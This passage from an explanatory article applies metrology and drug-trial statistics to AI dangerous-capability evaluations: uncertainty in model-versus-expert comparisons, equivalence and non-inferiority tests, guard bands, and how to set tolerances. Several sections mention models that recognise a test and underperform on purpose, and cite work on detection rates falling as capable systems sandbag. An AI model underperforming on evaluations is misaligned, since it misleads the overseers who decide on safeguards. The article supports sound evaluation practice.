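If the model and the experts answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared error. Suppose all twelve experts answer the model's 200 questions, their scores still have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the difficulty of the set adds a shared uncertainty of 1.5 points to both the model's score and the experts' score.

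The experts all had the same set, so the spread between them no longer reflects its difficulty. The evaluator therefore has to add the uncertainty from the set's difficulty to the experts' uncertainty, which becomes √(3.5² + 1.5²), or 3.8 points. The covariance is 1.5², or 2.25, so the combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 3.8² − 2 × 2.25), or 4.7 points. Leaving out the covariance would give 5.2 points.

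The gain is modest because most of the experts' uncertainty comes from who took part, which sharing questions doesn't reduce. The gain also depends on whether models and people find the same questions hard. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels assigned by question writers and the difficulty for the 22 models. Either people and models struggle with different questions or the writers judged difficulty badly. In the first case, the scores of people and models share little error, so subtracting one from the other removes little.

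Sharing questions helps more when the reference is another AI model, because no sample of people is involved. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each question and estimating the uncertainty from those differences, which automatically accounts for the covariance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test on which a model scores 50%, with a standard error of 4 points. Comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers can reduce the standard error of the difference to 1 or 2 points.

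Shared errors have the opposite effect when an evaluator *adds* or averages results. JCGM describes ten resistors, each of about 1,000 ohms, that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, but treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm. An evaluator who averages a model's lead over the same twelve experts across ten tests faces the same problem. If the experts are weak on every test, every lead is too large, and averaging does not remove that error.

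### Ratios need a different interval

Evaluators often report uplift as a ratio of success rates. In an invented trial with 50 novices in each group, 12 succeed with the model (24%) and 4 succeed with only the internet (8%), so the ratio is 3.

The 8% is very uncertain, and equal errors in either direction change the ratio by different amounts. The ratio would rise from 3 to 6 if the true rate without the model were 4%, but would fall only to 2 if it were 12%. A symmetric interval doesn't reflect this. In this trial it would run from −0.2 to 6.2, although a ratio of success rates can't be negative.

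The solution is to work with logarithms, which turn division into subtraction. JCGM notes that this makes products and quotients exactly linear, so the rule for differences applies again. If the two groups are independent, the steps are:

1. Divide each group's standard uncertainty by its success rate. This gives 0.25 for the group with the model and 0.48 for the group without it.
2. Square the two figures, add them and take the square root: 0.54.
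3. Multiply by 1.96 to get 1.06, and convert back from logarithms: e^1.06 is about 2.9.
4. Divide and multiply the ratio by this factor. The 95% interval runs from 3/2.9 to 3 × 2.9, or from 1.04 to 8.7.

The internet-only group contributes almost 80% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, so recruiting more people to use the model would narrow the ratio's interval only slightly. If nobody in the internet-only group had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined, but the difference between the groups would still be meaningful. In this trial the difference is 16 points, with an interval from about 2 to 30.

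Some studies instead report a ratio of *odds*, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The log method works for these too, but the ratio is different (3.6 rather than 3 in the invented trial). The 4.7 that CSIS cites for writing virus protocols is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that people with the model succeeded 4.7 times as often.

### Errors that push the score one way

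All of these intervals cover only chance variation. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) notes that recent efforts to put confidence intervals on AI test scores also concentrate on chance variation. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that using more questions and better estimators does not show whether a score carries over to the underlying ability.

Weak elicitation is easier to deal with than most biases because its direction is known. A bad prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability but seldom creates one, so the score understates the true ability. The same is true when a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose.

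Titration has a similar one-sided error, because chemists add a reagent until a signal appears and so always add slightly more than necessary. JCGM recommends assuming a distribution for the excess, correcting the result by the average excess, and including the remaining uncertainty in the total. Suppose an evaluator thinks that weak elicitation lowered the model's score by 0 to 8 points, with every value equally likely. The average is 4 points and the standard uncertainty is 8/√12, or 2.3 points. The correction raises the model's lead over the experts from 6 points to 10, with a combined uncertainty of 5.4 points and an interval from −0.7 to 20.7.

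That calculation depends on the range of 0 to 8, which is a guess. A more cautious evaluator could leave the score alone and add the full 8 points to the upper end of the interval, which would then run from −3.7 to 23.7. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) proposes a similarly lopsided interval for measurements with a known but uncorrected error, although it strongly recommends correcting the error where possible. Lowering the bottom of the interval by 8 points as well, to −11.7, would be wrong because weak elicitation gives no reason to think that the model might be that much worse than the experts.

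The reference can need an allowance too. If rushed or badly paid experts scored up to 5 points below their true ability, the model's measured lead is up to 5 points too large, and the lower end moves from −3.7 to −8.7. The two allowances do not cancel out, because nobody knows whether both errors are present. For an evaluator who wants to show that a model does not exceed the experts by more than the tolerance, the upper end matters, so the main concern is elicitation.

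Evaluators can roughly estimate the right allowance by experiment. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) treats capability elicitation experiments as a step in preparing an automated evaluation. If better prompts and tools raised the running example's score from 44% to 49%, the original set-up would have understated the score by about 5 points, apart from chance variation. This is a minimum, since an even better set-up might raise the score further. The experiment also reveals little about deliberate underperformance, which could persist under every prompt the evaluator tries.

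An early formal treatment of one-sided error came in December 2024 from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and estimate a model's level as the highest one that any test detects. They assume that a test for a level the model has not reached always comes back negative. The estimate can therefore fall short of the true level but never exceed it. (They call this bias positive, though by their own formula it is negative.)

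How far the estimate falls short depends on the tests' *sensitivity*, the rate at which they detect capabilities that the model has. If the sensitivity is a constant *r* and the model is well above the bottom of the scale, the chance that the estimate is more than *s* levels too low is e^(−*rs*), and the average shortfall is 1/*r*. The illustrations by Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10, and their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The average shortfall is then half a level with the more sensitive tests and two levels with the less sensitive ones. To be 95% sure of covering the shortfall, an evaluator would have to add 1.5 levels to the estimate in the first case and 6 in the second.

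These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to estimate. Their model is more useful for showing what happens when sensitivity falls as capabilities grow, which they expect if more dangerous systems have an incentive to underperform. With the worse tests and a danger threshold at level 5, there is just under a 10% chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the AI model reaches level 10. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. The shortfall at lower levels doesn't change, so evaluators using an elicitation allowance that worked for earlier models would have no warning that it had become too small.

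## Which rule should decide whether score and reference agree?

In the running example, the model scores 6 points higher than the experts, and the combined uncertainty of that gap is 4.9 points. An evaluator needs a rule to turn these two numbers into a verdict, and the common rules lead to different verdicts. With one rule, the evaluator would conclude that the model exceeds the experts, with another that the two agree, and with others that the data show neither.

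In the formulas below, *d* is the gap (the model's score minus the experts' average), *u* is its combined uncertainty and *T* is the tolerance. The rules differ mainly in whether the evaluator has to prove a difference or prove agreement.

### Testing for a difference

Researchers use a *significance test* to show that a treatment has an effect. They start by presuming that it has none, and give up that presumption only if the data would be surprising under it. In the same way, an evaluator can presume that the model is no better than the experts and calculate

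z = *d*/*u*.

If the model and the experts were equally good, z would exceed 1.645 5% of the time. An evaluator who accepts that error rate declares the model better than the experts whenever z is above 1.645.

If the evaluator treats the experts' 38% as exact, *u* is 3.5 points and *z* is 1.71, so the model counts as exceeding the experts. With the combined uncertainty, *z* falls to 1.22 and the model no longer does. Chance alone would produce a lead of 6 points or more 11% of the time.

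This rule suits the claim that a model is better than the experts, because the person making the claim has to prove it. It is a poor way to show that the two perform equally well, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small or too variable (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

### How laboratories check one another

Calibration laboratories compare their work by measuring the same object, such as a flow meter, in turn. The organisers then compare each laboratory's result with a reference value. According to *Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022), the main purpose is to check the uncertainties the laboratories claim. If a laboratory claims to measure flow to within 0.03%, its result should be about that close to the true value.

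ISO 13528, the standard that ISO (2022) publishes for such *proficiency tests*, includes two scores for this:

ζ (zeta) = *d*/*u*

E_n = *d*/√(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Each U is an *expanded uncertainty*, usually twice the standard uncertainty, so E_n is usually half of zeta. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, gives the conventional limits. A zeta score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between is a warning. An E_n between −1 and 1 counts as agreement.

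In the running example, zeta is 1.22 and E_n is 0.61, so the model and the experts agree by either score. But zeta is the same number as z in the significance test. A proficiency tester reports agreement after nearly the same calculation that would lead a researcher to report that the data show no difference.

Laboratories have two good reasons for this. First, two laboratories that measure the same meter are measuring the same quantity, so their results should agree unless someone has made a mistake. Second, a laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 1% instead of 0.03% would pass E_n more easily but lose customers who need precise calibrations. Neither reason applies to a model and a panel of experts, because nobody has grounds to presume that they are equally able, and a developer loses no customers by reporting a wide interval.

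Even among laboratories, the rule can misjudge a participant when the object they all measure is unstable, as Wright, Toman and colleagues (2016) show in *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons*. They propose adding "inconclusive" as a third verdict. Frahm and Wright describe a turbine meter whose calibration drifted by up to 0.23% between 2009 and 2012. Two laboratories that claimed uncertainties of 0.03% or less passed easily, but the meter was too unstable to check such a claim. In another comparison, every laboratory passed with a meter that added up to 12 times as much uncertainty as the laboratory's own equipment. When Frahm and Wright artificially doubled the scatter of one laboratory's repeated measurements, its E_n improved from 1.03 to 0.79.

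They recommend checking whether a comparison is conclusive before looking at E_n. One check requires the comparison to add no more than twice the laboratory's own uncertainty. Another requires at least 35% of the reference value's probability distribution to lie inside the laboratory's 95% interval. If the model takes the laboratory's place and the experts supply the reference, the running example passes both checks, with an uncertainty ratio of about 1 and an overlap of 60%. These checks catch a reference that is much more uncertain than the result being tested, but not a comparison in which both are very uncertain. Doubling both uncertainties in the example leaves the ratio unchanged and raises the overlap to 87%.

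Organisers can also divide the gap by a fixed value they set, so a laboratory gains nothing by claiming more uncertainty. But when the reference's uncertainty is more than 0.3 times that value, Eurachem recommends including it in the denominator, which again makes every laboratory's result look better when the reference is poor.

References also differ in how much trust they deserve. Rukhin's *Assessing Conformity of Two Laboratories* reviews tests of whether two laboratories' averages are equal, and formulates a separate hypothesis for cases in which one laboratory is a prestigious national institute whose value serves as the standard. The average of twelve experts does not have that standing, because it is as uncertain as the model's score.

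E_n is useful in AI evaluation when two teams run the same test on the same model. Suppose a developer reports 44% with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, and a government institute reports 52% with 3 points. If their errors are independent, E_n is 1.11, which counts as disagreement, while zeta is 2.2, which counts as a warning. The cause could be a wrong score, an uncertainty that is too small, or both. Perhaps one team elicited the model's ability better and the other did not allow for that in its uncertainty.

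### Starting from the presumption of a difference

Drug companies often want to show that two products are the same. For example, the maker of a generic pill has to show that the pill delivers as much of the drug into the blood as the original. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population. However, a trial can show that the difference is too small to matter.

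The standard method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared with the method that companies were using at the time. Schuirmann was a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration. To declare equivalence, the evaluator has to rule out a gap as large as the tolerance in each direction:

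(*d* + *T*)/*u* ≥ 1.645 and (*T* − *d*)/*u* ≥ 1.645.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the gap to lie between −*T* and +*T*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

The 90% interval in the running example runs from −2.1 to 14.1. With a tolerance of 10 points, the first condition holds easily, at 3.2, but the second fails, at 0.8. The evaluator therefore can't conclude that the model matches the experts to within 10 points, but the result doesn't show that they differ by more than 10 either. Schuirmann notes that a further study of the same products could still establish equivalence.

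For a safety claim, the evaluator needs only the second condition. Clinical researchers call this one-sided form a *non-inferiority test* because they use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, higher is worse. The running example passes with a limit of 15 points because the upper end of its interval is 14.1. With the earlier five-point tolerance, it could not pass however precise the test was, because the observed gap is 6.

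The pass at 15 points depends on the error rate. The 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end, extends to 15.7, above the limit. The model therefore passes if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the limit, but not if the evaluator accepts only 2.5%. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends specifying the tolerance in advance, and evaluators should do the same with the error rate.

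Under the older method that Schuirmann criticised, two products can fail because the trial was more precise. Companies tested for a difference, and if they found no significant one, they checked that the trial had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the tolerance. If it did, they declared the products equivalent. In his example, the tolerance is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the products pass. With a standard error of 2, they fail because the difference is statistically significant, even though it is well within the tolerance.

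The older method also has no fixed error rate. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence peaks at 6% in one of Schuirmann's examples and at almost 10% in a larger study, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. An AI developer who reports "no significant difference, and our test had enough power" is using this method.

### Guard bands

Engineers who inspect manufactured items use nearly the same rule as the non-inferiority test. JCGM's guidance on checking items against requirements describes this rule, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) has reissued the guidance as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

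The simplest approach, *simple acceptance*, is to accept an item whenever its measured value is within the tolerance limits. If the value is right at a limit, there is about a 50% chance that the item is actually outside. That chance can be large even when the value is well inside. In one of OIML's examples, a motor oil must have a viscosity between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. A sample measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8, so the probability that it meets the specification is only 66%.

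One remedy is to cap the uncertainty. OIML describes a rule for verifying measuring instruments that uses simple acceptance but limits the expanded uncertainty to a third of the largest permitted error. With a tolerance of 10 points, that cap would be 3.3 points. The running example's expanded uncertainty is 9.9 points, so the comparison would not qualify.

The other remedy is a *guard band*, a strip of width *w* inside the tolerance limit in which the inspector does not accept results. For an upper limit, the rule is to accept if

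*d* ≤ *T* − *w*.

A common choice, and the default in one ISO inspection standard, is *w* = 2*u*, which keeps the probability that an accepted item is over the limit to at most 2.3%. With a limit of 15 points, the guard band in the running example is 9.9 points, so the evaluator accepts gaps up to 5.1 and does not accept the example's gap of 6. If *w* = 1.645*u*, the rule is the same as the non-inferiority test at the 5% level, so the acceptance limit rises to 6.9 and the model passes. UKAS gives worked examples of rules that set the maximum probability of false acceptance directly.

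OIML treats tolerance limits as fixed constants, so evaluators who borrow this method need to account for the uncertainty in a limit calculated from a reference score. For example, an evaluator might add 15 points to the experts' 38% to get a limit of 53%, which is as uncertain as the 38%. If the guard band is based only on the model's uncertainty of 3.5 points, the highest acceptable score is 46.0%, and the model passes with 44%. With the combined uncertainty of the model's and experts' scores, the highest acceptable score is 43.1%, and the model fails.

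A guard band can also lie *outside* the limit, which makes it less likely that an item is wrongly rejected. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. A company applies the same kind of rule if it adds safeguards only after a test clearly shows that a model is over the limit.

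### What happens when the test gets worse

Suppose the evaluator had only 50 questions and three experts, with the same scores and the same spread between experts. Both uncertainties would double, and the combined uncertainty would be 9.9 points. The table shows the verdicts for both versions. (It uses bell-curve multipliers throughout. With only three experts, the t-distribution would widen the intervals further.)

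| Rule | 200 questions, 12 experts | 50 questions, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test, reference treated as exact | z = 1.71: exceeds | z = 0.85: not shown |
| Significance test, combined uncertainty | z = 1.22: not shown | z = 0.61: not shown |
| E_n between −1 and 1 | 0.61: agrees | 0.30: agrees |
| Equivalence within 10 points (90% interval) | −2.1 to 14.1: not shown | −10.2 to 22.2: not shown |
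| Exceeds by less than 15 points (non-inferiority test) | upper end 14.1: shown | upper end 22.2: not shown |
| Limit of 15 points with a guard band of 2*u* | accepts up to 5.1: not accepted | accepts up to −4.7: not accepted |

E_n improves from 0.61 to 0.30 although the evaluator now knows less. The equivalence test fails more clearly because the interval now extends past the tolerance at both ends, and the non-inferiority test, which passed before, now fails.

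Both results follow from dividing by *u*. As the uncertainty grows, *d*/*u* and (*T* − *d*)/*u* both shrink towards zero. The E_n rule counts a small *d*/*u* as agreement, so high uncertainty favours agreement, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to show disagreement. The equivalence test requires a large (*T* − *d*)/*u*, so high uncertainty makes agreement harder to show, and the burden is on whoever wants to show it.

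Suppose a model is dangerous, with a true lead of 15 points over the experts. E_n would indicate agreement about 15% of the time with 200 questions and 12 experts, but about 68% of the time with 50 questions and three experts. The non-inferiority test with a limit of 15 points would clear the model about 5% of the time in either case. With this test, a developer can't raise the chance of a false clearance by using fewer questions or experts, which is the main reason to use it for safety claims.

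Inspectors call the probability of accepting a bad item the *consumer's risk* and the probability of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. For a given measurement, moving the acceptance limit reduces one and increases the other. When the item is an AI model, the public bears much of the consumer's risk, and much of the producer's risk falls on the developer, who often designs the test.

### The cost of inconclusive results

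The main objection to equivalence tests is that they are too often inconclusive. In the running example, a model exactly as good as the experts would have only a 30% chance of passing with a tolerance of 10 points. With 50 questions and three experts, no score could pass. Developers might ignore a rule that nearly always returns "not shown", or set a tolerance so wide that passing is weak evidence of agreement.

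One reply is that a different rule would not supply the missing information, because with 50 questions and three experts, the data are compatible with both a model well below the experts and one far above them. But under E_n this result counts as agreement, which makes the lack of information harder to see.

Some results are also inconclusive because the evaluator tests a stricter claim than safety requires. If the evaluator keeps the upper limit of 10 points but drops the lower limit, the chance of clearing a model that equals the experts rises from 30% to 65%. Raising the upper limit to 15 points increases that chance to 92%. Statisticians have proposed equivalence tests that pass more often on noisy data, but these address a weakness of two-sided tests, which a safety claim seldom needs.

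Larger tests also help, and a developer who bears the consequences of an inconclusive result has a reason to fund them. This argument is weaker when experts are scarce, because some results will then stay inconclusive and some harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to clear a dangerous model.

### The probability that the gap is too large

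A decision-maker probably wants to know how likely it is that the model exceeds the experts by more than the tolerance. None of these tests gives that probability directly. Bayes' theorem does, but it requires a *prior*, a probability distribution for the gap that describes what the evaluator believed before the test. To get the updated distribution, the evaluator multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, which measures how well each possible gap explains the result, and rescales the product so that it totals 1.

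If the evaluator knew very little beforehand, the result depends almost entirely on the measurement. For errors that follow a bell curve, the probability that the true gap exceeds *T* is then

1 − Φ((*T* − *d*)/*u*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. In the running example, the probability is 58% for a tolerance of 5 points, 21% for 10 and 3.4% for 15. Clearing the model when this probability is below 5% gives the same verdict as the non-inferiority test.

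The advantage of a probability is that the evaluator can weigh it against the harm from each kind of error. Suppose wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting one. Then clearing a model is the better choice only if the probability that it is over the limit is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The running example, at 3.4%, is slightly below that threshold.

The difficulty is choosing the prior. OIML's guidance bases it on measurements of similar items, such as earlier resistors from the same machine. AI developers have only a few earlier models to use, and they usually intend the next one to be better. One evaluator might expect a new model to match the experts because its predecessor did. Another might expect it to lead by 20 points because the developer used far more computing power. The table assumes that each evaluator's prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of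 5 points, and gives the probability that the true lead is more than 15 points.

| Belief before the test | Before the test | After 200 questions, 12 experts | After 50 questions, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | – | 3.4% | 18% |
| Level with the experts | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 points ahead | 84% | 28% | 68% |

The evaluator who expects no lead would clear the model after either test, but was already almost certain that it was below the limit, and the smaller test barely changes that belief. An optimistic prior therefore has the same weakness as E_n, because a poor test can still support a reassuring conclusion. The evaluator who expects a large lead would not clear the model after either test, although the larger test cuts the probability that it is above the limit by two-thirds.

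Developers who use the Bayesian version should therefore fix the prior before the test and justify it with evidence that outsiders can check. They can also report the probability under a pessimistic prior and clear the model only if it passes under both priors.

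## How wide should the tolerance be?

In the running example, the non-inferiority test clears the model with a tolerance of 15 points but not with 10. We can't determine the right tolerance from the data, because it depends on how much harm a model could do if it beat the experts by 10 points, or by 15.

If a developer picks a tolerance that its test can meet, a less precise test leads to a wider tolerance. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of clearing a model that is exactly as good as the experts. At a 5% error rate, the tolerance must be about 2.5 times the combined uncertainty, which is 12 points with 200 questions and twelve experts, but about 25 points with 50 questions and three experts. A model with a true score of 60% would be within the 25-point tolerance of experts who average 38%, but not within the 12-point tolerance.

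Drug regulators, who call the tolerance a *margin*, are familiar with this temptation. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects the use of an "arbitrary achievable margin". If no trial of feasible size can rule out a difference that matters, the agency wants the company to admit that it can't demonstrate its claim to the expected standard.

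The evaluator also has to fix the tolerance before seeing the result, because every result passes if the tolerance is wide enough. A model with a true lead of exactly 10 points has a 5% chance of passing with a tolerance of 10. If the evaluator can switch to 15 whenever the model fails at 10, that chance rises to 26%. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing the margin later, since a company can hardly prove that it didn't do so in response to the data. It also doesn't let a company plan a wider margin because it expects the drug to have other advantages. By the same reasoning, a developer's hope that a model will help medical researchers doesn't justify a wider tolerance on virology.

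### Working back from the harm

The most direct way to set the tolerance is to start with a threat scenario and estimate how much help from a model would make it unacceptably more likely. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a framework of this kind for uplift. They divide people's performance with the model by their performance with only conventional tools, and plan the study around the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, which is 5 in their example.

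The study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an uplift of that size. If it finds no significant uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test, with limits fixed in advance, before anyone claims safety. The invented trial with 50 novices in each group shows why. Its estimated uplift was threefold, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 8.7, so it found some uplift but couldn't rule out a fivefold one.

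The framework doesn't derive the 5. Deriving it would require numbers for the threat scenario, including how often people succeed without the model. Suppose policymakers would accept at most four extra successes per 1,000 attempts at some dangerous laboratory step.

| Successes per 1,000 attempts without the model | Most they would accept with it | Largest acceptable ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
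| 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 104 | 1.04 |

A tolerance of 5 is right in the first row and far too wide in the other two. A ratio also has a maximum when scores can't exceed 100%. If people without the model average 25% on a task, even a perfect model could only reach a ratio of 4, not 5.

At the other extreme, if nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a previously incapable person capable, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true unaided success rate is zero, but a small trial can't establish that. If none of ten people succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

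Their review of published studies lists uplift ratios from 0.94 to 2.5, several without a sample size. None is near 5, but that doesn't support a tolerance of 5, because an evaluator who chose it for that reason would be setting the limit from the results.

### Keeping part of a known effect

A tolerance can also come from past evidence. When an effective treatment for a deadly disease exists, researchers usually can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug can be somewhat worse and still pass, but not so much worse that it loses the existing drug's benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets this tolerance, called the margin, in two steps. M1 is a cautious estimate of the existing drug's whole effect, and M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors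 would accept losing, usually half.

The FDA's example is a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack:

1. Pooled placebo trials showed that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points.
2. The lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, which became M1.
3. The FDA decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.
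4. A trial of the new drug, reteplase, ruled out a rise in deaths of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved it.

This procedure allows separately for uncertainty in the past effect and in the new trial. FDA statisticians note that it amounts to adding the two standard errors. If they are equal, their sum is 41% larger than the result of the usual formula for combining them. The FDA regards the excess as an allowance for small changes in conditions since the old trials.

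In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the known effect could be the protection provided by most people's lack of expertise. Suppose past studies found that experts succeed at a laboratory task 40 percentage points more often than novices, with a 95% interval from 30 to 50. M1 would be the lower bound, 30 points. If the evaluator decides that a model may remove at most half of that barrier, the tolerance is 15 points, and an uplift trial must rule out an increase of more than 15 points in novices' success rate.

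The calculation assumes that the barrier is still as high as it was in the old studies. The FDA calls this the *constancy assumption*. The assumption failed for streptokinase because death rates among heart attack patients were falling for other reasons, which left fewer deaths for the drug to prevent. The FDA switched to ratios of death rates, which were more stable. The trial of a later drug, tenecteplase, had to rule out a death rate 1.14 times that of its comparator, and the upper confidence limit for the ratio was 1.10.

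Conditions change faster in AI. If search engines with built-in AI answers have already cut the gap between novices and experts to 20 points, a further 15-point reduction would remove three-quarters of what remains. Using ratios might not help, since nobody has shown that they stay constant as novices' ordinary tools improve.

The choice of half is also open to dispute. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical industry statisticians, called the decision subjective and probably often not well understood. It wanted M1 alone to be enough to show that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version kept M2 without redefining it.

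The European Medicines Agency accepts a retained fraction as statistical protection but not as a clinical justification, because half of a large effect may be far too much to lose. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover comparisons of safety, but the European draft does. It bases the margin for those comparisons on an acceptable increase in risk, which again depends on the consequences. Past evidence is still useful for setting an upper limit, because a tolerance that lets a model remove the whole barrier is too wide in any threat scenario.

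### When the reference sets its own tolerance

When nobody knows how large a difference would matter, regulators have based the tolerance on how much the reference itself varies. Some drugs, for example, reach very different levels in the same patient's blood from one dose to the next. Regulators allow generic versions of these drugs wider limits than usual, arguing that patients already experience that variation with the original.

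The FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity* (2017) applied the idea to biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made in living cells. The FDA preferred a margin based on scientific knowledge but acknowledged that companies often lack one. It recommended 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original product, partly to keep the copy's values within the original's usual range and partly to give tests with a practical sample size enough power. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1*, calculate that ten batches of each product give an 87% chance of passing when the true difference is an eighth of a standard deviation.

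In the running example, the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, so this rule gives a tolerance of 18 points. A model just inside that limit would outscore about 93% of the experts and still count as matching them. In the table, the scores stay at 44% and 38%, and only the spread among the twelve experts changes.

| Standard deviation between experts | Tolerance | 90% interval for the gap | Matches the experts? |
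|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 9 points | −0.4 to 12.4 | not shown |
| 12 points | 18 points | −2.1 to 14.1 | shown |
| 20 points | 30 points | −5.1 to 17.1 | shown |

The model fails against the most consistent panel and passes against the other two. With twelve experts, each extra point of spread adds 1.5 points to the tolerance but less than half a point to each side of the interval. This rule therefore makes the test easier to pass as the data get noisier, the opposite of an equivalence test with a fixed tolerance.

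Some of the spread may not reflect differences in ability. Suppose each of the twelve experts answered 200 questions. If the evaluator had given them only 20 each, luck with the questions would have raised the standard deviation from 12 to almost 16 points, and the tolerance from 18 to about 23. Recruiting a mixture of specialists and generalists, or paying so little that some experts rush, would also widen the tolerance.

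In its draft, the FDA warned that a noisy laboratory method generally doesn't justify a wide margin, and told companies to improve the method or repeat the measurements. It also reserved the right to adjust margins that came out too wide or too narrow. But even a perfectly measured spread wouldn't justify using the rule for safety evaluations. Patients already take the more variable batches of an approved drug, but a few virologists scoring 60% doesn't make it safe to give everyone a model that scores that high.

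When the FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018, it cited comments about the cost and efficiency of development, including the number of batches and the statistical methods, not concern that the margin was too lenient (FDA, 2018). An executive at Sandoz, which makes biosimilars, warned that true biosimilars could fail by chance, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Pfizer complained that the draft left open how to choose a clinically meaningful margin, which is the problem the 1.5 was meant to avoid.

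### How sure to be

A tolerance determines how large a lead is acceptable, but the evaluator also has to decide how much risk to take that the true lead is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, but their recommended settings, a 5% error rate and 95% power, allow a 5% chance of each mistake. The common choice of 80% power is worse, because it allows a 20% chance of a miss. For a rule to reflect the difference in harm, the evaluator has to quantify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

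Let *p* be the probability that the model exceeds the tolerance, given the data. If the evaluator clears the model, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If the evaluator restricts it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is cheaper when

*p* × cost of a miss < (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

If a miss costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, this simplifies to

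*p* < 1/(1 + *R*).

With *R* = 20, this gives the earlier limit of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table applies the rule to a tolerance of 15 points and the running example's combined uncertainty (4.93 points before rounding). It assumes that the evaluator had almost no information before the test.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Highest acceptable probability of exceeding the tolerance | Largest observed lead that passes |
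|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 16.7% | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 4.8% | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.2 points |

The observed lead of 6 points passes as long as a miss costs less than about 28 times as much as a false alarm.

Nobody can state that ratio precisely. Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million in delays and lost use, and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. If missing the dangerous model raises the chance of a pandemic by 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of the miss is $1 billion and the ratio is 20. With an increase of 1 in 10,000 the ratio is 2, and with 1 in 100 it is 200. Reasonable people could hold any of these views, because no one has observed how often access to such a model leads to an attack. They could also disagree about the value of a life or how to weigh the public's losses against the developer's.

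The rule isn't very sensitive to the ratio. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 lowers the largest passing lead by only 3.3 points, while cutting the tolerance from 15 points to 10 lowers it by 5. With a more precise test, the ratio would matter less. If evaluators can agree only that the ratio is between 20 and 100, they could use 100 and accept some extra false alarms.

The rule simplifies the harm by treating a model one point over the tolerance as just as harmful as one 30 points over, and a model just under the tolerance as harmless. Evaluators could replace the single harm value with a curve that rises with the lead, but they would then have to estimate the whole curve.

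### The dispute over numerical thresholds

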